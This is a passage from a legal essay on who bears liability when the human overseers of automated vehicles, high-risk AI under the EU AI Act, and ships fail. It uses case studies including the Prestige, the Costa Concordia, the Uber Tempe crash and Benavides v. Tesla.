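The vehicle has to prompt each of these tasks, and it must be able to stop safely by itself if it loses its connection. In the original shuttle accident the software sent no alert, so the supervisor would not have breached any of the four duties by missing the cyclist. Her employer's instruction to watch all six screens goes well beyond what the German statute requires, but the cyclist's lawyer might still argue that ignoring a screen was negligent.

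The shuttle company, as keeper, must maintain the vehicle and make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. It is strictly liable except in cases of force majeure, roughly an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have averted. For vehicles driving autonomously, the statute doubles the usual cap on this strict liability, to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and €2 million for property damage. Claims above the cap require proof of fault.

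The supervisor can also be personally liable, but only for fault. German law presumes that a driver who causes an accident was careless unless the driver proves otherwise. The supervisor is not a driver, so an injured person has to prove under the general law of negligence that the supervisor was careless. The keeper must take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor. This insurance protects her even if the keeper is bankrupt, and the insurer can normally recover its payments from her only if she caused the harm intentionally or seriously breached the policy.

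The German supervisor has a statutory right to insurance but no immunity from prosecution. If her carelessness injures or kills someone, the ordinary offences of negligent injury and negligent homicide apply. The British user-in-charge has immunity from driving offences, though no statute bars claims for compensation against that person. A legislator who wanted to protect the shuttle supervisor properly could combine the German right to insurance with the British immunity.

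### The "computer driver"

In the United States, injured people usually have to prove that someone was negligent or that a product was defective. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in vehicle safety, argue that a product liability case over complex software costs too much to bring after an ordinary crash. In their 2023 article *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, they propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. The manufacturer would be liable if the car drove in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. The victim would need evidence of how the car drove but would not have to find the mistake in its code.

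Widen and Koopman's proposal is close to Huberman's, but they would make the manufacturer pay, rather than whoever deployed the machine, because the manufacturer designed the computer driver and can improve it. They do not treat the computer as a legal person with money of its own.

They also think that engineering levels are a poor basis for liability, and distinguish four operating modes by what the human and the computer are doing:

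| Mode | Who does what | Who has the duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A person steers, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking | The person |
| Supervisory | The computer steers for long periods while a person watches the road | Mainly the person, but the manufacturer may share liability if the design makes adequate supervision unrealistic |
| Autonomous | The computer drives and nobody has to watch | The computer driver, so the manufacturer is liable |
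| Testing | The manufacturer tries out an unfinished system on the road | Mainly the manufacturer, which has to run the test safely |

The "awkward middle" in Widen and Koopman's title covers the supervisory mode and the moments when control passes between computer and person. If the person takes over voluntarily, the duty of care passes at once. If the computer requests the takeover, it keeps the duty until the person has had time to respond, which Widen and Koopman put at a minimum of ten seconds. Handing over just before a crash does not end the computer's duty. A person may need more than ten seconds in a difficult situation, so allowing the minimum does not guarantee that the handover was fair.

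### Ten seconds on a motorway

The commuter's car is driving itself at 110 kilometres per hour while he reads the news on its built-in screen. The car detects roadworks that it is not designed to handle and issues a transition demand. The screen goes blank, an alarm sounds and his seat vibrates. The 2024 Act sets no fixed period for his response, but suppose the regulator has accepted ten seconds, the minimum in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. In that time the car travels about 300 metres.

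The table shows several versions of what might happen next:

| Time | Event | British rules | Widen and Koopman's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car issues the demand | His immunity continues | The computer driver keeps the duty of care |
| 4 seconds | The car drifts out of its lane and hits a motorcyclist | He has committed no driving offence, and the insurer pays | The manufacturer pays if a careful driver would have stayed in lane |
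| 7 seconds | Alternatively, he takes the wheel | He becomes the driver, with a defence for trouble the car caused | The duty passes to him, but the manufacturer remains liable for danger the computer created |
| 10 seconds | Alternatively, he has not responded | His immunity ends | He can now be partly at fault for not responding |
| 14 seconds | The car has stopped in its lane, and a van hits it | He may face prosecution | He and the manufacturer may share liability |

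The motorcyclist is better off under the British rules, because the insurer has to pay even if a careful human would have made the same mistake. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, a computer driver that drove as well as a careful human has not breached its duty. However, their proposal places the cost directly on the manufacturer, whereas the British insurer must pay first and then try to recover the money.

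In the version in which he takes over after seven seconds, the car may already be so close to a lorry that no driver could avoid a collision. The Act protects him if the offence results from what the car did while he was the user-in-charge, unless his own driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. The Law Commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street. The person who then takes the wheel is driving in the wrong direction, but should not be guilty of an offence merely for taking over a car in that position.

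If he does nothing for ten seconds, his immunity ends, though failing to respond is not itself an offence. If the car parks itself safely and legally, he has probably committed no offence. If it stops in a motorway lane, the Law Commissions thought he could be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily and perhaps of careless or dangerous driving. They described him as liable for anything the car does from then on, but his liability under the Act is narrower. The Act treats him as a driver who behaved as he actually did, and does not attribute the car's behaviour to him if he did not bring it about. A prosecutor would therefore have to rely on what he did or failed to do, such as ignoring the alarm.

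The commuter has one more defence. The car's authorisation required it to deal safely with his lack of response, and he keeps his immunity if the offence resulted from its failure to do so. He only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This defence may not help him if the car stopped in its lane, because the Law Commissions considered a controlled stop in lane an acceptable minimum. The manufacturer could therefore meet its obligations with a manoeuvre that exposes him to prosecution.

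That would be harsh if a heart attack had kept him from responding. The Law Commissions called the existing law on medical emergencies at the wheel unsatisfactory and recommended a specific defence for Scotland. The Act's chapter on the user-in-charge contains no such defence, so he would have to rely on the general criminal law.

The van driver's claim also depends on when the self-driving feature switched off. If it still counts as engaged after fourteen seconds, he can claim from the commuter's insurer without proving fault. If it switched off after ten, he may have to prove that the commuter was negligent, although the same insurer would probably pay. The commuter has more to lose, because an ordinary motor policy may not compensate him for his own injuries. The authorisation for each feature has to specify how it is engaged and disengaged, and this detail could determine who gets compensation.

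### Driver assistance leaves both with the person

None of this protects someone who uses a driver-assistance feature, because he is still the driver however well the feature performs. If he doesn't watch the road, he can face prosecution, and his insurer may have to compensate anyone he injures.

A feature's name can obscure the driver's legal position. Tesla long sold its most advanced assistance system as "Full Self-Driving", though drivers had to supervise it. In November 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reported that the company had renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. The new name is more accurate. The Law Commissions recommended making it an offence to market a feature as "self-driving" without authorisation, because a driver who believes the name may stop watching the road.

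The bright line between assistance and self-driving lets people know whether they have to pay attention, but their ability to pay attention does not change there. The passivity that led the Law Commissions to excuse a user-in-charge also affects a driver whose assistance feature almost never makes a mistake, as the fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles suggest. Widen and Koopman's supervisory mode deals with this better, because a court could also ask whether the manufacturer had done enough to keep the driver attentive, for instance with a camera that detects when he looks away. The driver would still have to watch the road, but he would not necessarily bear all the liability if the design made that so difficult.

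## Overseers of high-risk AI under European Union law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor. It mostly leaves cars, ships and aircraft to their own safety legislation, so it does little for the shuttle supervisor.

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks the patients in its emergency department by urgency. A nurse oversees the ranking and can move anyone up or down. One evening, with thirty people waiting, a woman comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. The software ranks her near the bottom, and the nurse glances at the list and doesn't change it. The woman is having a heart attack, and waiting three hours for treatment permanently damages her heart.

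The European Commission's draft guidelines classify this kind of software as high-risk even if a clinician reviews its output, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). If the software also gives clinical guidance on individual patients, it will probably count as a medical device, and the rules for high-risk AI and medical devices may both apply.

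### From the manufacturer to the nurse

The Act calls the company that develops the software the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the hospital to put in place, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the nurse should be able to:

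- understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the ranking correctly
- ignore or reverse the ranking, or decide not to use the software at all
- stop the software so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, the hospital must suspend its use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

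Neither article imposes a duty on the nurse. Her role-responsibility comes from the hospital's assignment, her contract and the rules of her profession. This arrangement resembles the ISM Code, under which a shipping company must give the master the support the job requires, but the nurse has much less authority than a master. She can overrule the software about one patient, but Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff, so if she thinks one nurse cannot check thirty rankings, the Act gives her no power to insist on a second nurse.

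Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for instance by recognising faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though there can be exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

### Who can be fined

A provider or deployer that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or, if it is a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower figure. These penalties, set out in Chapter XII of the Act, apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A nurse who oversees a system as a hospital employee is none of these, so a regulator cannot fine her under the Act even if she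 was careless.

A doctor who runs a practice alone would be both deployer and overseer, and a regulator could fine her as a deployer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reproduces the Act's definition of a deployer, which includes natural persons who use an AI system professionally under their own authority. A public hospital, however, may not be fined at all, because each country decides how far fines apply to its public bodies.

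### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates.

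Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If a private hospital installs the triage software in early 2027 and the manufacturer never significantly changes the design, the hospital may never have to comply with Article 26. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep selling an old design, which is a problem if that design is hard to oversee.

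The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff in the use of AI. Providers and deployers now need only help their staff learn about AI, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent, trained overseers remains.

### Who compensates the patient

A fine under the AI Act goes into public funds, so the woman has to seek compensation another way. Her claim against the manufacturer depends on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Products marketed before then remain under the 1985 directive.

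The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and a product that is less safe than the law requires is defective. The manufacturer is strictly liable, but the woman must still prove the defect and show that it caused her injury. The directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the woman need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

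One wrong ranking does not establish a defect, because even good triage software will sometimes miss an unusual heart attack. The patient would have a stronger case if the software regularly underrated women with her symptoms. Breach of a mandatory safety requirement can also create a presumption of defect if the requirement was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, she could try to argue that a ranking is defective because nobody can sensibly check it.

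The nurse's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because the directive rules out a reduction when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. The manufacturer may still be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

The woman can also sue the hospital under national law, where she would usually have to prove that somebody was careless. Hospitals generally have to pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness, and this hospital may itself have been at fault for leaving one nurse to check thirty rankings.

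The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 would have made the claim against the hospital easier. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed, under certain conditions, that a failure such as not monitoring the software as instructed had led to its harmful output. The woman would still have had to establish fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs proof. The proposal would not have protected the nurse, since a claimant could have used the same presumption against her.

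### Suing or disciplining the nurse

Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive bars claims against an employee who oversees AI. Her protection depends on where she works.

In Germany, the patient could sue the nurse for negligence. The labour courts then divide the cost between employer and employee. The hospital bears all of it if the nurse was only slightly careless, they share it if she was ordinarily careless, and she usually bears it herself if she was grossly negligent. But this division does not bind the patient, so if the hospital is bankrupt, even a slightly careless nurse may have to pay. In France, the highest civil court decided in 2000 that employees who stay within their assigned task are not liable to third parties, with an exception for intentional crimes. A nurse in a private French clinic is therefore protected from such claims much as the master of a laden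 tanker is under the 1992 oil pollution convention.

The hospital could also warn or dismiss her under national employment law. Her best defence might be that it gave her too little training or too many patients, which Article 26 will make a breach of the hospital's own duty. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets countries adopt rules or allow collective agreements on employers' use of AI that favour workers more than the Act does. Such an agreement could forbid a hospital to discipline anyone for overruling the software in good faith.

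The possible proceedings over the woman's injury are:

| Proceeding | Against whom | What it depends on | What it means for the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability claim | Manufacturer | A defect that caused the injury | Her mistake does not reduce the patient's claim |
| Claim for the hospital's own fault | Hospital | Poor staffing, training or procedures | She may be a witness |
| Claim for an employee's fault | Hospital | Carelessness by the nurse at work | Her conduct is the main issue |
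| Personal negligence claim | Nurse | National law | Possible in Germany, generally barred in France |
| Fine under the AI Act | Manufacturer or hospital | Breach of Article 14 or 26, once they apply | She cannot be fined as an employee |
| Disciplinary action | Nurse | Employment law and professional rules | Possible even if no patient suffers harm |
| Prosecution | Nurse, and in some countries the hospital | National criminal law | Possible whoever pays the patient |

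### Duties that people cannot reliably perform

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the online digest of the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task that humans cannot reliably do is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". People stop paying attention to a mostly reliable machine, so they are least prepared when it fails, which is the situation for which the law requires their oversight. Overseers then take the blame for a design failure.

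Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit during a simulated fire, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. However, people fleeing a building are not trained overseers, and the experiment does not show how often a nurse would miss a bad ranking.

The argument continues with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

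B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking a ranking costs the hospital €2 of the nurse's time and prevents a loss of €500,000 once in every 10,000 cases. The expected loss is €50 per case, so skipping the check is negligent. But if the hospital uses software precisely because it detects patterns that no human can see, the burden of checking its output "approaches infinity". Htin thinks that the formula then gives courts no useful standard, and that they will tend to infer carelessness from the fact that there was an accident.

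However, a person who omits an impossibly burdensome precaution is not negligent under the formula, as Htin acknowledges some people argue. The danger to the nurse is that judges may underestimate the burden in hindsight. The objection is also more of a problem for the manufacturer than for her under the AI Act, because if nobody can oversee the software effectively, the manufacturer has not met Article 14 and should not be selling it for triage.

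That conclusion may be difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, while the hospital controls many causes of the bias, such as workload, training and the working environment. They argue that Articles 14 and 26 should be read together, so that the hospital has to address the causes it controls. They also worry that manufacturers will merely add a warning about automation bias to the manual, although Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

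A single decision rarely proves automation bias. The nurse may have left the woman near the bottom of the list because she trusted the software too much, or because she considered the symptoms herself and came to the same wrong conclusion. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the times of her decisions. Approving thirty rankings in a minute would suggest that she relied too heavily on the software.

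It can also be unclear what the right decision was. In one of their examples, a recruitment system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the manufacturer's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer might still consider the selection fair. Without agreement on what counts as fair, nobody can say whether the overseer was wrong to accept the system's output.

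Manufacturers might respond by encouraging overseers to overrule the software too often. In triage, each time the nurse overrules the software to move a patient up the list, somebody else waits longer.

### Making the duty achievable

Htin would make it negligent for a hospital to put a person in charge of AI without designing the job around human abilities. The nurse might have to record her own estimate of each patient's urgency before seeing the software's, and reconcile the two if they differ. She would also train on examples of the software failing. Htin would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. These measures are sensible, though recording a separate estimate takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

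*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring and recommends at least three layers of oversight. In the hospital, the nurse would correct individual rankings in real time. A systemic layer would look for patterns, so an analyst who reviewed several months of results might discover that the software underrates women's heart attacks and have it retrained. A compliance layer would make sure that the hospital and manufacturer met their legal obligations. Layered oversight is a good answer to the claim that everything depends on the nurse's vigilance, since she could hardly find such a pattern from one patient, but it doesn't help the first few women whose heart attacks the software underrates.

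The researchers tried a template based on this framework in four fields, including recruitment and air traffic control. In recruitment, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests the template can expose badly designed jobs, but the researchers did not measure whether it prevents harm. They also warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. A hospital that wants competent overseers may therefore have to let its nurses do some triage without the software.

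For systems made up of several AI agents, *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that real-time oversight may be infeasible and suggests building in limits before deployment. For example, the hospital might connect its triage software to agents that order tests and allocate beds. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft guidelines would let regulators treat such a combination as a single system, which is high-risk if any part has a high-risk use. A nurse could not follow every exchange between the agents, but the manufacturer could prevent them from cancelling a test or sending a patient home without a doctor's approval.

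It is unclear whether such limits would satisfy Article 14. The article allows built-in safeguards and lets oversight measures vary with the system's autonomy, but it also requires that people can oversee the system while it is running. A stop button would be of limited use unless the department could continue safely without the agents, which would require enough nurses who still knew how to rank thirty patients themselves.

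## Ship's masters and safety drivers who were blamed or prosecuted

A prosecutor can charge the person on watch even when a rule makes someone else pay. In several well-known accidents at sea and on the road, companies and insurers faced the large bills while an individual went to prison or got a criminal record. These accidents show how courts have treated people with very different amounts of control. They are not evidence of how often this happens, because they became well known for their severity or disputed verdicts.

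### The *Prestige*

In November 2002 a storm damaged the *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker carrying fuel oil off north-west Spain. Its master, Apostolos Mangouras, needed shelter, but Spain, Portugal and France refused to let the ship dock, as Day (2016) reported for Reuters. After six days the tanker broke in two and sank. It spilled 63,000 tonnes of oil, which fouled nearly 3,000 kilometres of coast, according to NDTV's *Spain Court Finds Captain, British Insurer Liable for Prestige Oil Spill*.

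In 2013 a Spanish court acquitted Mangouras of crimes against the environment, noting that the ship had the necessary papers despite its poor condition, but sentenced him to nine months for disobeying the authorities during the emergency (JURIST, *Spain court acquits 3 individuals in 2002 oil spill*, 2013). Spain's Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in January 2016 and sentenced him to two years in prison. It faulted him for sailing in dangerous conditions when he knew the ship's structure was weak, and for carrying at least 2,000 tonnes too much oil. Maritime Professional's *Captain Mangouras Scapegoated Again* (2016) objected that it was unorthodox for the Supreme Court to revise the lower court's findings of fact.

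The Supreme Court's criticism of Mangouras is most convincing for the time before the storm because, if the court was right about the facts, he could have refused to take the ship to sea in that state. Dave Heindel of the International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents seafarers' unions, described the judgment as part of a 14-year attempt to deflect blame onto an old man (Splash247, *Prestige ruling 'an utter travesty of justice'*). His complaint is most convincing for the six days after the storm, when Mangouras had far fewer options because a master's overriding authority does not extend to opening a country's harbours.

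The Supreme Court also held Mangouras civilly liable, as IOPC Funds (2016) recorded. It held the ship's owner liable as well, and the owner's insurer, the London P&I Club, liable for up to $1 billion, although it had not yet fixed a sum. Some news reports described the court's finding as recklessness and others as gross negligence. The difference matters because only knowing recklessness should remove a master's protection from such claims under the 1992 oil pollution convention. A master's protection therefore depends on how strictly a national court reads that exception.

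A retired captain could never have paid more than a tiny part of the bill. Spain had also sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the *Prestige*, but a federal court in New York dismissed the case.

### The *Hebei Spirit*

On 7 December 2007 the supertanker *Hebei Spirit* was at anchor off South Korea when a crane barge broke loose from its tugs and hit it, causing the country's worst oil spill. A lower court ruled in favour of the tanker's master, Jasprit Chawla, and its chief officer, Syam Chetan, but an appeal court convicted them in December 2008 for doing too little, too slowly, to reduce the leak. Space Daily's *Court jails tanker officers over SKorea's worst oil spill* (2008) reported sentences of 18 months for Chawla and eight months for Chetan. Both were also fined.

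The only charge against Chawla and Chetan that carried a prison sentence was destroying their own ship. In April 2009 the South Korean Supreme Court annulled their prison terms but upheld those of the barge master and one of the tug masters, according to IOPC Funds (2009). The appeal court then cleared the two men of destroying the tanker. Their conviction for causing pollution stood, as Maritime Risk International's *Hebei Two Free* noted.

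The officers went home 550 days after the accident, having spent part of that time in prison and part on bail, barred from leaving the country. Stephen Cotton of the transport workers' federation called the appeal court's judgment "scapegoating" in Professional Mariner's *Deck officers facing prison in South Korea freed on bail*. This seems fair for the charge of destruction. A slow response to a leak might justify a penalty for pollution, but it is hard to see how it amounts to destroying a ship that someone else's barge had just hit.

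The companies' criminal penalties were tiny by comparison. The tanker's owner and Samsung Heavy Industries, the company behind the barge operation, were each fined 30 million won, which *Top Court Holds Samsung, Hebei Guilty of Oil Spill* (Park, 2009) converted to $22,300. Compensation was separate and much larger. Under the 1992 convention, the tanker's owner and its insurer had to pay it first, even though another company's barge had caused the collision. The convention protected Chawla and Chetan from having to pay for the spill, but it could not prevent their imprisonment.

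### The *Costa Concordia* and the *Solong*

Some masters deserve most of the blame they get. On 13 January 2012 Francesco Schettino was in command of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, with more than 4,200 people on board, when it left its planned route and passed close to the Italian island of Giglio. It hit rocks and partly capsized, and 32 people died (DW's *Italian court upholds Costa Concordia captain's conviction* (2016)). Schettino could have avoided the accident by staying on the route. He also left the ship during the evacuation, and a coastguard officer angrily ordered him to go back.

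An Italian court convicted him in 2015 of manslaughter, causing a shipwreck and abandoning his passengers. Italy's highest court upheld the 16-year sentence in May 2017 (Euronews, 2017). His lawyers argued that he had prevented a worse disaster by steering the sinking ship towards the shore, and that defective generators and flooding had caused the deaths. Even if these claims were partly true, they concerned how bad the accident became after he had put the ship on the rocks.

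Five people besides Schettino received sentences of up to three years, including the company's crisis director, who had played down the disaster and delayed the response, according to The Maritime Executive's *No More Appeals for Schettino*. The shipowner, Costa Crociere, avoided possible prosecution by paying a €1 million fine. The owner and its insurers also had to deal with the wreck, and gCaptain (2017) describes its recovery as the most expensive in maritime history.

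The *Solong* collision is a more recent example of serious personal fault. On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship was sailing from Scotland to Rotterdam on autopilot, with its master, Vladimir Motin, alone on the bridge. It ran at 16 knots into the *Stena Immaculate*, an anchored tanker carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The explosion and fire killed Mark Pernia, a sailor at the *Solong*'s bow.

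A London jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter in February 2026. His lawyer accepted that he was at fault but denied gross negligence, and said that Motin had tried unsuccessfully to switch off the autopilot and change course (MarineLink (2026)). Before sentencing, the judge had to decide whether Motin had failed to keep a proper lookout and not noticed the tanker until about the moment of impact, or had noticed it and carried on without steering clear or sounding an alarm. The judge preferred the first explanation and sentenced him to six years (Baker (2026), *R v Vladimir Motin*).

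Motin had ample means of preventing the collision, since the tanker was not moving and he was free to turn. He also routinely sailed without the bridge watch alarm that the SOLAS convention requires, which sounds if the officer on watch stops showing signs of activity and so provides a simple check on the human overseer. Baker did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision, but treated its absence as evidence of complacency, which reduced the credit Motin got for his good record. Its absence also raises the question of whether the company was monitoring safety on the ship, as the ISM Code expects managers ashore to do.

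The prosecution asked for a contribution to its costs of £66,981. The judge refused because he could not say that Motin had the means to pay a meaningful amount. Motin clearly could not pay for two damaged ships and a lost cargo either. Those claims go mainly to the *Solong*'s owner, who can normally cap its total liability.

### Guidelines on fair treatment

In 2006 the IMO and the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for working conditions, issued guidelines on how to treat seafarers after a maritime accident. Under these guidelines, governments should investigate quickly, detain seafarers no longer than necessary, and provide interpreters, access to legal advice and protection against self-incrimination. Shipowners should keep paying wages and help the crew get home. In 2025 the IMO's legal committee adopted further guidelines for seafarers detained on suspicion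 of a crime.

The guidelines are not binding and do not change national criminal law. They were already in place when South Korea held Chawla and Chetan for a year and a half. They also deal with procedure, so a country could follow every recommendation and still convict a master of something largely beyond his control.

Insurance can get a master out of custody, but it can also allow a court to set higher bail. Spain held Mangouras for 83 days, until the shipowner's insurer paid his bail of €3 million. He could not have paid this himself, but in *Mangouras v Spain* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights accepted the sum, partly because of his professional relationship with those who provided the money.

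### The Uber test car

After some road accidents, too, the company has paid while an individual has faced charges. In March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving software. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night.

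The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
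| 1.2 | Registers that a collision is imminent but makes no emergency stop | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause.

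The board also found many faults at Uber. The company's engineers had designed the software not to brake hard when a crash was already unavoidable, even though braking would have softened the impact, and relied on the driver instead. They had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests. Uber had also removed a second employee who used to ride in the car. It could use footage from a camera pointing at the driver to check afterwards whether its drivers were watching the road, but rarely did. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

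In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). Uber had meanwhile settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

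The investigators' "probable cause" is not a verdict on Vasquez, because the board does not assign fault. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. These limits allowed the board to explain in one document both what she did wrong and how her employer had made it more likely. A prosecutor has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime.

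### *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American jury can divide fault more finely in a compensation claim. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He looked down and reached for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 100 kilometres per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

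McGee, the driver, could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's product was also defective. In August 2025 the jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

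In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an American group that campaigns for free enterprise, filed a brief supporting Tesla. The group points out that the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability, whereas Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It considers punitive damages inappropriate if a manufacturer followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risk, or can show that somebody else was mainly responsible.

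The point about strict liability is good, because a defective product does not prove that its maker behaved outrageously. The argument about who was mainly responsible is much weaker. A driver who looks at his phone when he should be supervising the car will nearly always bear most of the fault, so this argument would almost never allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose design encouraged him to stop watching.

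The Florida legislature could also change the rules. Electrek reports that a lobbying firm has begun working for Tesla in the state on liability for driver-assistance systems.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses this as a metaphor for a human operator who has limited control over a complex automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails. Here the human protects the technology and the reputation of the people who designed and managed it. Elish says this can happen by accident or by intention.

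One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to judging their mistakes without considering the badly designed control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

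Her concept is about automated systems, but it can be extended to ships if we ask how much control the accused had over the harm. Applied to the six cases, it gives mixed results:

| Person | Own fault | Control over the harm | A moral crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangouras (*Prestige*) | Disputed; serious if the Supreme Court was right about the facts | Considerable before the storm, little after it | Partly |
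| Chawla and Chetan (*Hebei Spirit*) | At most a slow response | Little over the collision, some over the size of the spill | Yes |
| Schettino (*Costa Concordia*) | Grave | Extensive | No |
| Motin (*Solong*) | Grave | Extensive | No |
| Vasquez (Uber) | Serious | Probably enough to prevent the death or reduce the impact | Partly |
| McGee (Tesla) | Serious | Enough to stop in time if he had watched the road | No, since the jury also held Tesla liable |

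Vasquez is the hardest to classify. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. If the distraction was typical, Uber should have expected it, and a second employee or regular checks of the camera recordings might have prevented it. But she was watching a television show, which she could control more easily than a wandering mind, and she knew the car's software was experimental.

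Vasquez's case suggests that Elish's metaphor combines two complaints, that the operator gets more blame than she deserves and that the company gets less. The complaint about Uber is much stronger. The two are worth separating because charging Uber would not have made Vasquez innocent, and dropping the case against her would not have held Uber to account for removing the second employee.

The supervisor in the original shuttle accident, who looked away to help a sick passenger, fits the description of a moral crumple zone better than Vasquez does. If a prosecutor charged her but not the company, her case would resemble that of the *Hebei Spirit* more than the Uber case.

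### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

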